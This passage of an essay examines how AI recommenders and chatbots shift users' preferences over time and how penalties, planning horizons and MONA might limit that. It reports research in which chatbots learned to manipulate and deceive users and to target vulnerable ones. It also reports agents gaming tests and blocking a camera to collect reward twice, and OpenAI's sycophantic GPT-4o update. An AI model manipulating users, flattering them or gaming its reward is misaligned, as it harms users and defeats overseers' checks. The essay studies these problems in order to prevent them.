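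Users' judgment also has some value. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated their chatbot without knowing which version they had and said whether they would want the same one again. If anything, they liked the more sycophantic version less, though the differences were small. According to the paper, companies may already have tuned their models to the amount of flattery users prefer. That amount could still be harmful over half a year, and a preference between two chatbots is weak evidence of whether someone would accept the person he is becoming.

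Only a long break from the app before the question would help. If 1% of the remaining shift fades each day, 74% of the shift is left after a month, and half is left after 69 days.

Carroll and colleagues propose that a policy passes if every self the person might become would prefer it to a system that does nothing. The man would probably accept help with cooking both on his first evening and today, but on his first evening he might well have refused conversations that replaced his brother. The rule protects both his earlier and present selves, and it is very strict. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes, and they suggest that such a result may be a reason to reconsider building the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who would instead weigh past, present and expected future selves against one another. Someone would then have to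 choose the weights.

A more modest option would be to ask people on the first evening which changes they would welcome, and to restart the baseline for those changes alone. The woman would have named drinking less. The man might have said he wanted company until he made some friends, but he would not have named losing touch with his brother. The chatbot can't have influenced these answers yet. But the answers would leave out any good change that the person couldn't have imagined wanting, and the philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences change people in ways they cannot judge beforehand.

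## What happened when such penalties were tried on simulated users?

In the main test so far, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on simulated users in 2022, with and without a penalty for changing what users want. The penalty worked well on a recommender that planned ahead and much less well on one that considered only its next recommendation. Because the researchers had programmed the users' preferences, they could check estimates of those preferences against the truth, which nobody can do with real people.

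### A world in which changing people pays

Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, somewhere between 0° and 360°, and so is each item of content. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between the two: 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. At every step the recommender shows a slate, meaning a particular mix of items, and the user picks one. The chance of picking item x is proportional to

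(share of x in the slate) · exp(β_c · x·u)

Here x·u is the item's value to a user with taste u, and β_c, which is unrelated to the penalty weight β, sets how consistently people pick what they like. Carroll and colleagues made β_c depend on the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. When shown an even mix of everything, a user at 80° gets an average value of about 0.45 from each pick, while a user at 270° gets about 0.86. A recommender rewarded for engagement therefore gains by moving people towards 270°, where they choose more predictably. Users start near 130°, give or take 20°.

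The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Simulated users expect future slates to look like the latest one, but they overestimate the share of its most common items. If two-thirds of the slate is political arguments and the rest is cooking, they expect eight-ninths of future content to be political arguments. They then tend to adopt tastes that the expected content would satisfy, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have.

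With a random feed, users mostly drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove them to the other peak. A myopic recommender, which counted only the immediate reward, pushed them the same way but less strongly.

### Learning how people change from what they pick

A real company would not know any of these rules, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network only on what a company could record, the slates and the picks. They generated 10,000 ten-step user histories, used 7,500 for training and kept the rest for checking.

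At each step, the network takes a user's history and assigns probabilities to a range of likely preferences for the next step. The choice rule turns these into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the picks users made. The training data don't include preferences, so the network has to infer how preferences change from their effect on choices.

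Predicting how someone would change under a new recommender takes four steps:

1. Give the network the user's history so far, and get its estimate of their preferences.
2. Let the new recommender choose the next slate.
3. Draw a pick at random, using the predicted probabilities.
4. Add the slate and the pick to the history as if they had really happened, and start again.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast. In a check with 1,000 users, the forecast of their drift under a random feed looked much like their true drift.

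But a forecast starts from the user's current state, which an earlier recommender may already have changed. Calculating the penalty requires estimating how the same user's preferences would have developed with a different feed from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues trained a second network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would then have developed. These predictions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts, partly because the method recovers only the initial preferences and loses everything else about the user's state of mind at the time.

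### Two reference paths and one objective

The penalty compares the user's actual preferences with two reference paths. The first holds the initial preferences, u₀, fixed for the whole run, which Carroll and colleagues call a very crude standard. The second is the natural preference shift, u_t^rnd, the path the same user's preferences would have taken with a random feed from the start. The first path corresponds to a starting-state baseline, and the second to an initial inaction baseline with a random feed as the no-op. The experiment did not test a stepwise baseline.

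The recommender's training maximises

Σ_t E[x_t·u_t] − ν₁ · D(u, u₀) − ν₂ · D(u, u^rnd)

where x_t is the item picked at step t, ν₁ and ν₂ are the penalty weights, and the distance from a reference path v is

D(u, v) = Σ_t E[x_t·u_t − x_t·v_t]

The value of the picks to the current user, x_t·u_t, appears in all three parts of the objective. Collecting those terms and rescaling leaves

Σ_t E[x_t·u_t + ν₁′ · x_t·u₀ + ν₂′ · x_t·u_t^rnd]

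In other words, the recommender earns reward for content that users like now, would have liked at the start, and would have liked after a random feed. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, which is the same as setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one-third. (One algorithm in their appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it. This looks like a misprint, because the derivation beside it subtracts.)

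This distance is based on the value of what people pick, so it can miss a change in their tastes. Suppose a recommender moves someone's taste from 130° to 270°, and they then pick an item at 200°, halfway between. The item is worth 0.34 to them under either taste, so the distance at that step is zero even though their taste has moved 140°.

### The penalty did most for the system that planned ahead

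The first results come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whose true preferences were available for scoring. Each figure is the total over a run, averaged across 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Value to current preferences (engagement) | Value to initial preferences | Value to random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
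| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement but had the lowest total. Its users ended up choosing things that, on average, they would have disliked after a random feed. With the penalty, the same kind of recommender had the highest total, but its engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though few companies would agree.

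The penalty raised the myopic recommender's total by about 3 points, compared with nearly 10 for the long-horizon one. The distance from the natural path, calculated as engagement minus the value to random-feed preferences, fell from 8.58 to 0.71 for the long-horizon recommender but only from 3.70 to 3.10 for the myopic one.

Both recommenders trained against the same penalty, which measured each user's whole accumulated shift. But the myopic one's training didn't account for how a slate would affect later penalties. By the time a shift showed up in its score, the slates that caused it had already been shown. A developer could therefore choose a baseline that counts slow drift in full and still get little protection if training rewards the system for one session at a time.

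In the last row of the table, the penalized long-horizon recommender's picks were worth 5.28 to users by their current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones, so the distance from the initial preferences is −0.93. Because the formula allows negative distances, the penalty had become a small bonus for showing people things they used to like more than they do now. This is a mild form of a problem with any baseline built on initial preferences, which is that it pulls towards what a person used to like.

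### Training on the learned model

A company could not train a recommender on its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon experiment with the learned user model in place of the simulated users. They also used the model to estimate each recommender's total and compared the estimates with the true totals.

| Trained on | Penalty | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
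| Simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Learned model | No | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Learned model | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender trained only on the learned model did almost as well as the one trained on the simulated users themselves, with a true total of 15.52 against 16.05. This is probably the paper's most encouraging result, since a company could build only the version trained on the learned model.

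The model's estimates were fairly accurate for the penalized recommenders but much too high for the unpenalized ones. For the worst recommender, the estimated total was more than double the true one. The estimated value to random-feed preferences was positive for both unpenalized recommenders, at 2.05 and 1.48, but the true figures were −1.09 and −1.83. A developer who relied on these estimates would have thought a severe problem was modest.

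The model also underestimated how much the penalty would reduce engagement. For the recommenders trained on the simulated users, it estimated a 3% reduction, when the true reduction was 30%.

The estimates correctly order each pair of recommenders with and without the penalty, which is the comparison a developer would need most. Carroll and colleagues stress that the estimates put the recommenders in the right order, but the estimates reverse the two penalized ones, which are separated by a small gap.

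The training data is a likely reason for the errors. In half of the histories, the recommender showed the random mix 80% of the time, and in the other half it chose slates without regard to the user. Few of those users would have developed the preferences that people develop when a recommender pushes them hard, so the network had few examples of such preferences to learn from. Better data would have to come from people who had already been pushed that hard, and nobody should want to collect such data on purpose.

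### How far the result can be trusted

Carroll and colleagues scored the recommenders on the same three quantities that the penalized ones had been trained to maximise, so it is unsurprising that the penalized ones came out ahead. The scoring weighted the three quantities equally. If we change only those weights and keep the four recommenders as they are, the penalized long-horizon one stays in first place as long as each reference path counts for at least 23% as much as current engagement. The paper also plots the simulated users' preferences, which stayed visibly closer to the reference paths under the penalized recommenders.

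The short runs are a bigger limitation for studying slow drift. A move from 130° to 270° in ten steps averages 14° a step, which even a crude per-session limit might catch. Spread over 180 evenings, the same change would be less than 0.8° an evening. The simulation divides its circle into 36 bins of 10° each, so it could represent such a small shift only as an occasional jump to the next bin. Its users also form their expectations from the latest slate alone and don't build up trust. The experiment therefore leaves out habituation and most of the ways that drift could compound, which might matter over six months.

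The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues note that a "none of these" option would solve this. That option could change the results a good deal, judging by *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of people's opinions under a recommender. In that model, a user who always clicks ends up biased towards the recommendations, but one who clicks less as their opinion moves can keep the drift below a limit they choose. Such a user has to notice the drift first, which may be hard, since participants in the trial by Teng and colleagues found a persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

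The network must also be given the choice rule. When Carroll and colleagues gave it a slightly wrong rule, it still estimated preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation could. Larger errors in the rule worsened both its preference estimates and its predictions of picks, so a developer would have some warning, though not a certain one, because different preferences can lead to exactly the same picks.

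### Is a random feed natural?

In this experiment, the penalty counted the random feed's pull towards 80° as the users' own movement. Carroll and colleagues offer the natural path only as one example of a probably safe shift, and accept that a penalty based on it will also discourage some harmless changes.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking. They object that the penalty ignores meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because so much good cooking uses them. A recommender that changed this taste would lose reward under the 2022 penalty if a random feed would have left the dislike in place. They suggest that a recommender should predict how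 an item will change someone and ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn people about what they will see. They concede that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues themselves criticize scoring a system by natural preferences. Such scoring gives up on helping people develop in ways they would not have managed alone, and it can still reward harmful influence. For example, Derek, the would-be poet, never pursues poetry without his assistant's encouragement, so on the natural path he keeps wanting to be a poet. An assistant scored by those natural preferences does best by making him a miserable poet, which takes his preferences off the natural path entirely. The 2022 objective would soften this problem because it also counts what the user wants now.

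They also consider a stricter rule that forbids any departure from the natural path and maximises current satisfaction within that limit. In most of their examples, only a system that does nothing obeys this rule.

### Later simulations

No later study appears to have trained a system with a preference-shift penalty and followed simulated users over many sessions. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning for language models considers only immediate preferences and does not penalize their degradation over time. They also note that most simulated users last only a few sessions, and that scenarios become less realistic as simulations get longer.

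*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a related experiment with a recommender that balances clicks against the user's tendency to consume harmful content. The method looks for the best policy at the point where the user's interests have stopped changing, so it doesn't have to add up a long series of small shifts. In a simulation that started from real film data, it beat the alternatives on both clicks and harm. But it penalizes only harm, so a recommender could change someone's tastes completely without losing reward if the new tastes were harmless.

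Language models have since made it possible to simulate users who talk. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from such users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The paper considers further safety training and filtering out bad replies with other language models as remedies, but not a penalty on preference shifts. Its result still matters for designing one, because a penalty on the average shift could miss this kind of targeting. If a chatbot moved 2% of its users across the whole scale from 0 to 1 and left the others alone, the average shift would be only 0.02.

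The longest of these simulations covers 50 days. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students who quarrel, make up, confide in each other and sometimes consult a chatbot. They compared six styles of chatbot with a classroom that had no chatbot, which amounts to an initial inaction baseline. They used a second language model to determine how much each consultation changed the student. In all ten classrooms, a chatbot that affirmed everything left students less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than students without a chatbot. A chatbot that focused on solving problems made no consistent difference.

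Some of these results follow from the rules of the simulation. In the classroom without a chatbot, self-reliance can never fall, because every way of dealing with a worry except consulting a chatbot raises it. Dependence compounds by design, since a more dependent student is more likely to consult the chatbot and less likely to chat with classmates. Tamai and Dan acknowledge this and note that their figures do not measure effects on real people. They did not train a model with such a penalty, but a classroom like theirs could help compare different baselines over many sessions.

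Other simulations with repeated sessions aim instead to help an AI system learn what its user wants. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) rewards an agent for writing notes that capture everything a simulated user has revealed about their preferences. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar goal and runs for 20 sessions. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them. Preferences change during the test, but the changes follow a script, and the agent's task is to keep up with them. None of these tests measures whether the agent itself would change a user's preferences.

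Learned user models are also used to raise engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on a model that predicts people's reactions, much as Carroll and colleagues did, but without a penalty. The recommender earned the highest long-run reward within the simulation. The paper describes the user model as a useful stand-in for real reactions, not an oracle, and the 2022 estimates show how much that caution matters when a recommender is free to change people.

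Simulated users based on language models introduce their own errors. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) showed such users five pages of recommendations, the last two of which contained nothing they liked. Users described as highly active kept browsing anyway and reported more satisfaction than they should have. A penalty that inferred preferences from this browsing would pick up a preference that the users had not been programmed to have.

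*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users are really observational studies. A language model fills in whatever the description of a user leaves out, such as their politics or religion, and may fill it in differently when the chatbot changes. Two groups of simulated users given different chatbots may then differ from the start, which random assignment prevents among real people.

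*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that language models playing people changed their opinions more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts each time. The simulation also became less accurate as the simulated opinions moved away from real people's starting opinions. A stepwise penalty that ignores small changes might therefore look useless in tests of slow drift on simulated users, even if real people change in a few large steps that it would catch.

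## How far ahead should the penalty and the system look?

In the 2022 simulation, the penalty was much better at restraining a recommender that planned ahead than one that considered only its next recommendation. "How far ahead" can mean three different lengths of time, and a developer who gets one right can still miss a slow change because another is too short.

The planning horizon is how far into the future training rewards the system for results. The look-ahead is how far into the future the penalty counts an action's effects. The observation period is how long researchers follow real people to find out how they change. In the earlier example, each conversation moves the man in the new city towards the chatbot only after 30 days, so setting any one of these three lengths to 14 days is enough to miss the change.

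| Length set at 14 days | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Observation period | The trial ends before any effect appears, and the researchers report that the chatbot changes nobody |
| Look-ahead | The researchers know about the effect, but the penalty stops counting 16 days before it begins, so no session costs anything |
| Planning horizon | The penalty counts the shift on the day it appears, but training doesn't connect that loss with a conversation 30 days earlier |

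The failure in the last row goes away if the penalty predicts the shift and subtracts it on the evening of the conversation. A long look-ahead can therefore partly replace a long planning horizon.

### When influence starts to pay

Researchers have disagreed about how far ahead AI systems should plan. Some wanted to keep systems short-sighted so that they gain nothing from changing people, but others had found harmful influence in systems that plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain how both can be right. A longer horizon gives a system time to learn slower kinds of influence. It can also make the gains from influence outweigh the losses, or reveal later losses that make influence less worthwhile.

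Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, which costs the system 100 points once and then earns 100 points a step, is their example of influence that becomes worth its cost. If leaving him alone earns nothing, the totals are:

- planning one step ahead: −100
- planning two steps ahead: −100 + 100 = 0
- planning three steps ahead: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that plans one step ahead leaves Bob alone. If it plans two steps ahead, it has no reason to prefer either leaving him alone or converting him, and if it plans three steps ahead, it converts him.

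Suppose influencing a user loses C points once and then gains g extra points at every later step. Over H steps the net gain is (H − 1) · g − C, which is positive when H is greater than 1 + C/g. If a chatbot loses 100 points by pressing the man to stay in and talk, and then gains 2 points every later evening because he does, it comes out ahead from a horizon of 52 evenings. Training would therefore discourage the pressure if it used monthly results but encourage it if it used quarterly ones.

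Discounting limits this sum. If each later reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, the gains total at most g · γ / (1 − γ), which is 9g when γ is 0.9 and 99g when γ is 0.99. The chatbot loses 50g by applying pressure, so the gains never make up for this loss at 0.9, however long the training runs, but eventually do at 0.99.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, every policy that maximises total reward permanently switches the person's preferences once the planning horizon is long enough. The theorem assumes a finite, deterministic model in which the person has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can reach a situation where one particular action switches the person permanently from the original set to the other. It also assumes that the average reward per step after the switch can exceed the best average without it by some positive margin,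 with each reward judged by the preferences the person has at the time.

The proof works because the system loses a fixed amount of reward getting to the switch, then gains the margin at every step afterwards. If it loses 1,000 points and the margin is half a point, influence makes up the loss after about 2,000 steps. The theorem doesn't establish how long is long enough in any real case, and it adds up rewards without discounting, so a low γ could remove the incentive. Assuming the switch is permanent simplifies the proof but isn't essential, since Bob goes back to his old preferences whenever the system does nothing, and the system still gets more reward by converting him.

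### When a longer horizon reveals a cost

Clickbait is the opposite case, because a misleading headline earns more today but makes the reader trust the feed less afterwards. Suppose a news story earns 6 points from a trusting reader and clickbait earns 10, but anything shown straight after clickbait earns only 1. A system planning one step ahead picks clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait first earns 10 + 1 = 11, while news followed by clickbait earns 6 + 10 = 16, so a system planning two steps ahead starts with news.

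Whether the system ever shows clickbait depends on what "two steps ahead" means. If training consists of separate two-step episodes, the system learns to show clickbait at the end of each one, because nothing after that counts. If the system instead makes a new two-step plan at every step, it always shows news, because it replans before reaching the step where it would show clickbait. Carroll and colleagues call these two meanings episode length and planning depth.

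A chatbot trained on simulated courses of 30 sessions has the same gap, because influence in the last few sessions goes unpenalized if its effects appear after the course ends. A penalty that checks every predicted future on one fixed date also has this gap, which is why the last 30 conversations added no penalty in the example with the 30-day delay. Looking 60 days ahead from each session would count them all, but the penalties would then no longer add up to the man's shift on any one date.

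Lengthening the horizon can also create an incentive to influence someone and then remove it. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and one point less at each step after that. The system can't stop once it has started. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points against 5 for leaving the person alone. Over six steps, it earns 10 against 6. Influence stays ahead through 15 steps, when the totals are 19 and 15, and falls behind at 16. The falling rewards resemble a person getting used to something that was exciting at first. If each step were a week, a company planning a quarter ahead would have an incentive to influence people, but a company planning a month or half a year ahead would not.

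When a system can influence people in several ways, removing one kind of influence may introduce another. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender for which a longer horizon removes clickbait but also gives the system enough time to learn how to addict viewers. They add that nobody has established whether real recommenders learn such strategies.

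### Short-sighted systems that plan ahead anyway

A developer may not know how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube predicted how long a viewer would keep watching in that session if shown each video, and recommended the one with the longest predicted time. The method looked short-sighted because it chose one video at a time.

But how long a session lasts depends on what the system recommends later in it. Each time the company retrains the prediction model on recent sessions, the model learns what tends to follow a video under the current recommender. Choosing the video with the best prediction then improves on that recommender, and the next round of data comes from the improved version. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle eventually leads to the same choices as explicit planning over the whole session, if the predictions are accurate enough.

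The period the metric covers therefore matters more than the number of steps in the training code. Suppose a chatbot is trained one reply at a time, but each reply is scored on a prediction that the user will return within 28 days. The chatbot could then behave as if it were planning a month ahead.

### How much the distant future counts

The usual way to set the penalty's look-ahead is to use the discounted average from the earlier rollouts, in which a lasting change that begins n sessions from now keeps γ^n of its size. With daily sessions, a change that begins 180 days from now keeps 16% when γ is 0.99, but only about six parts in a billion when γ is 0.9. With the lower γ, no practical β would make the chatbot avoid an effect six months away.

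Raising γ may remedy this, but it also weakens the penalty for effects that start soon and then fade. Because the weights always add up to 1, spreading them over several years leaves less for the next few weeks. If a shift starts at once and fades by 1% a day, the penalty counts only a fraction of its initial size, equal to (1 − γ) / (1 − 0.99γ). The last column of the table shows this fraction.

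| γ per session | Sessions until the weight halves | Lasting change that starts in 180 sessions | Change that starts now and fades 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | Almost 0 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 16% | 50% |
| 0.996 | 173 | 49% | 29% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 84% | 9% |

No row does well in both columns. A designer could drop the requirement that the weights add up to 1, but the penalty for any lasting change would then grow very large as γ approached 1, and the designer would have to reset β every time γ changed.

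The figures also depend on the length of a step. With 20 replies per evening session, a γ of 0.99 per reply leaves 82% of the weight after one evening and about 0.25% after a month. A γ of 0.99 per session is equivalent to about 0.9995 per reply.

### Why a very long look-ahead favours silence

A long look-ahead requires a model that predicts people far into the future, and small errors in such a model grow over time. Suppose 1% of a shift really fades each day, but the developer's model assumes half of 1%. After a week, the model predicts that 97% of the shift remains, and the true figure is 93%. After 180 days, it predicts 41%, and the true figure is 16%. If the model instead assumes that 2% fades each day, it predicts that only 3% remains after 180 days. An error that nobody would notice in a week of data could therefore make a penalty based on the 180-day prediction two and a half times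 too large or six times too small.

Even with a perfect model, the earlier problem would remain, because small differences in people's lives can grow until almost any action looks like it has a large impact. Lindner and colleagues add that this matters less if only unusual actions have such effects, because a system can do its job without taking those actions. A chatbot can't do its job without replying, though, so this doesn't help if ordinary replies have such effects.

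An invented example shows how the penalty then fails. A harmless reply earns 1 point and makes a difference of 0.001 to the man's life. A manipulative reply earns 1.2 points and makes a difference of 0.02. Silence earns nothing and makes no difference. Any difference grows by 5% a day until it reaches the maximum of 1.

| Look-ahead | Difference from the harmless reply | Difference from the manipulative reply | Values of β for which the harmless reply scores best |
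|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.004 | 0.086 | About 2.5 to 231 |
| 120 days | 0.35 | 1 | About 0.31 to 2.9 |
| 180 days | 1 | 1 | None |

At 30 days the designer can choose almost any β. At 180 days the two replies have equal penalties, so the manipulative one scores highest when β is below 1.2, and silence scores highest when β is above 1.2. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers who start with a high β and lower it until the system begins to act may go straight from a value at which it does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

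Better prediction doesn't help here, because a system that could trace more of the consequences of each reply would find more differences to count. Measuring only broad features, such as how often the man sees friends, removes some irrelevant detail, but chance events can change broad features too. Naiff and Goel give the example of someone who lifts a finger. The movement eventually alters the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, and a different person is born. They suggest counting only effects somebody could have predicted. On that view, the penalty should include the likely loss of the man's football friends if he stays in every Thursday, but not his failure to meet someone he might have met on a bus he missed.

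The distance measure can make matters worse. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that slightly disturbs the Earth's motion and calculates that this will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the measure counts the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be a trivial change by comparison. Nobody would build this measure into a chatbot, but a long look-ahead lets small, certain, unimportant changes build up until they outweigh the ones that matter.

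### When the evidence is shorter than the change

Looking further ahead than the observation period means guessing the shape of the curve. Suppose the man's shift is 0.245 on day 28, at the end of a four-week trial. Each conversation might have added 0.01, with 1% of the shift fading each day, or 0.0128, with 3% fading. Both explanations fit that result, but the shift on day 180 would be 0.84 under the first and 0.43 under the second. A survey halfway through the trial would show a shift of 0.131 under the first and 0.148 under the second. If the scale is in standard deviations, then by the earlier sample-size formula, telling those two figures apart would take more than 50,000 people in each group.

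Companies usually observe people for less than four weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, while the companies judge their business by the quarter or the year. When a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a one-week test would capture 15% of the final effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

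The workshop nevertheless agreed that short tests usually get the direction right. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision the company would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off the parts of its ranking formula that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

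These reversals fit the clickbait example, because the harm eventually reduced the use that the companies were measuring. The man's chatbot is different because, if he comes to depend on it, his use goes up in the first month and stays up, so short and long tests of his activity would both look good. A longer test helps here only if researchers also ask about something other than use. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of recommender companies. When they moved from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly measured it by retention, which can leave problems such as addiction untouched or make them worse.

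### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users is the best-documented case of a company relying too much on short-term reactions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

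A few days later, OpenAI described the checks the update had passed. Its standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users' response was positive. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. It also said the new training signals had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

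All three lengths were short in this case. Training scored individual responses, no part of the score covered later effects on users, and the user test mainly measured whether people liked the model. But the case is limited evidence about slow drift, because expert testers sensed the problem before release and other people noticed it within days. A good test of single conversations might have caught it. A chatbot that changed people over six months might produce no such complaints.

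OpenAI's remedy has the same weakness as any judgment by a person's later self, because the chatbot has had months to influence that judgment. For example, once Bob believed the conspiracy theories in his feed, he would give the feed the highest rating.

Several papers from 2026 argue that this reliance on quick reactions is still normal. Denton and colleagues call it alignment myopia. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which AI first made the doctors more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. Training a model to follow written principles reduces the reliance on users' ratings, but they point out that it still generally judges one output at a time. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models that serve people's well-being, attributes the problem partly to usage-based pricing and retention targets, which reward quick, pleasant exchanges. It adds that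 companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking people again later, because they often can't judge advice until they have followed it.

Long-term studies exist, but Denton and colleagues give three reasons why the results are seldom used in training. Diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run on a large scale, changes in someone's life are hard to trace to a particular model behavior, and results usually arrive after the developer has finished building the model. *Long-term Measurements* proposes converting such results into limits or reward signals, for example by having the system estimate from a user's messages whether they are losing a skill. The proposal is untested, and a wrong estimate could penalize a chatbot when the user was only tired.

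### A short-sighted system with a far-sighted penalty

One practical design gives the system a short planning horizon and the penalty a long look-ahead. Tonight's score then excludes the extra use that a more dependent user would bring next month, but still includes a forecast of the harm.

The closest tested method is MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system to maximise

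immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made before seeing what happens. The overseer could be a person, a fixed formula or another AI model. Rewards from later steps don't count towards the current step, so training doesn't encourage the system to act now to increase later rewards. For a preference penalty, approval would be −β times the forecast drift.

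In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. MONA prevented this. The model trained with MONA scored lower during training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not written. In a small grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block a camera to collect the same reward twice, and MONA prevented this too. None of the experiments involved changing what a person wants.

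MONA would also help with plans that take more than one evening, which idle rollouts penalise. If an overseer understands why the chatbot asks the man on Monday about his father's death, they can approve that conversation as a sensible first step towards Tuesday's letter to his brother.

The method can't prevent flattery that is rewarded within a single reply, which Farquhar and colleagues say needs other remedies. The system can still gain by making a reply look better to the overseer than it is. Approval also must not depend on what happened after the system acted, because the multi-step schemes could return when the researchers allowed this.

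This last condition complicates forecasting drift. A forecast becomes more accurate when the developer keeps updating it with what happened to the chatbot's users, but the same retraining cycle gave YouTube's one-video-at-a-time method a long horizon. The chatbot might learn, for instance, to shape how people answer the follow-up survey. Fitting the forecast to experiments on older or different chatbots would be safer, but the forecast would be less accurate for the new one.

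### Several look-aheads and early warnings

A designer can also use several look-aheads at once. In the discounting table, a penalty that took the largest of the figures for γ at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would count 92% of the fading effect and 84% of the delayed one, while averaging the three would count 50% and 33%. But if the three estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, the largest will be too high by about 0.85 of that size on average, even for a chatbot with no influence.

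The longest forecast can prompt human review instead of entering the penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact estimate as a signal to ask a human designer for feedback. A 30-day forecast could set the nightly penalty, while a worrying 180-day forecast would prompt a closer review of the chatbot's behaviour. An error in the long forecast would then waste a reviewer's time rather than train the chatbot to stay silent, as it would if it entered the penalty.

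Researchers can use early indicators to forecast later outcomes without modelling each person's daily life. From people whose later outcomes are already known, they learn a rule that predicts those outcomes from short-term measurements. They then apply the rule to a new experiment, and the resulting prediction is called a surrogate index. For the man, measurements from the first two weeks, such as how sad he feels when a conversation ends, might predict how often he rings his brother in the sixth month.

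*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions this requires. Surrogacy means that once we have the prediction from the early measurements, also knowing which chatbot somebody used wouldn't help us predict the outcome any better. It would fail if a chatbot's memory began to matter only in the third month. Comparability means that early measurements and later outcomes have the same relationship in the old data and the new experiment. A rule learned from people who used a search engine might not hold for people who confide in a chatbot.

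The choice of indicator could even reverse the conclusion. In the month-long British trial, engagement ratings for the friendly chatbots fell while attachment grew, so the ratings alone would have been a falsely reassuring early sign. Training against an indicator makes it even less reliable, since a chatbot can learn to change the measurement without changing the outcome. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2023 finding of this kind, in which a learned reward no longer tracked the result the designers wanted after too much training on it.

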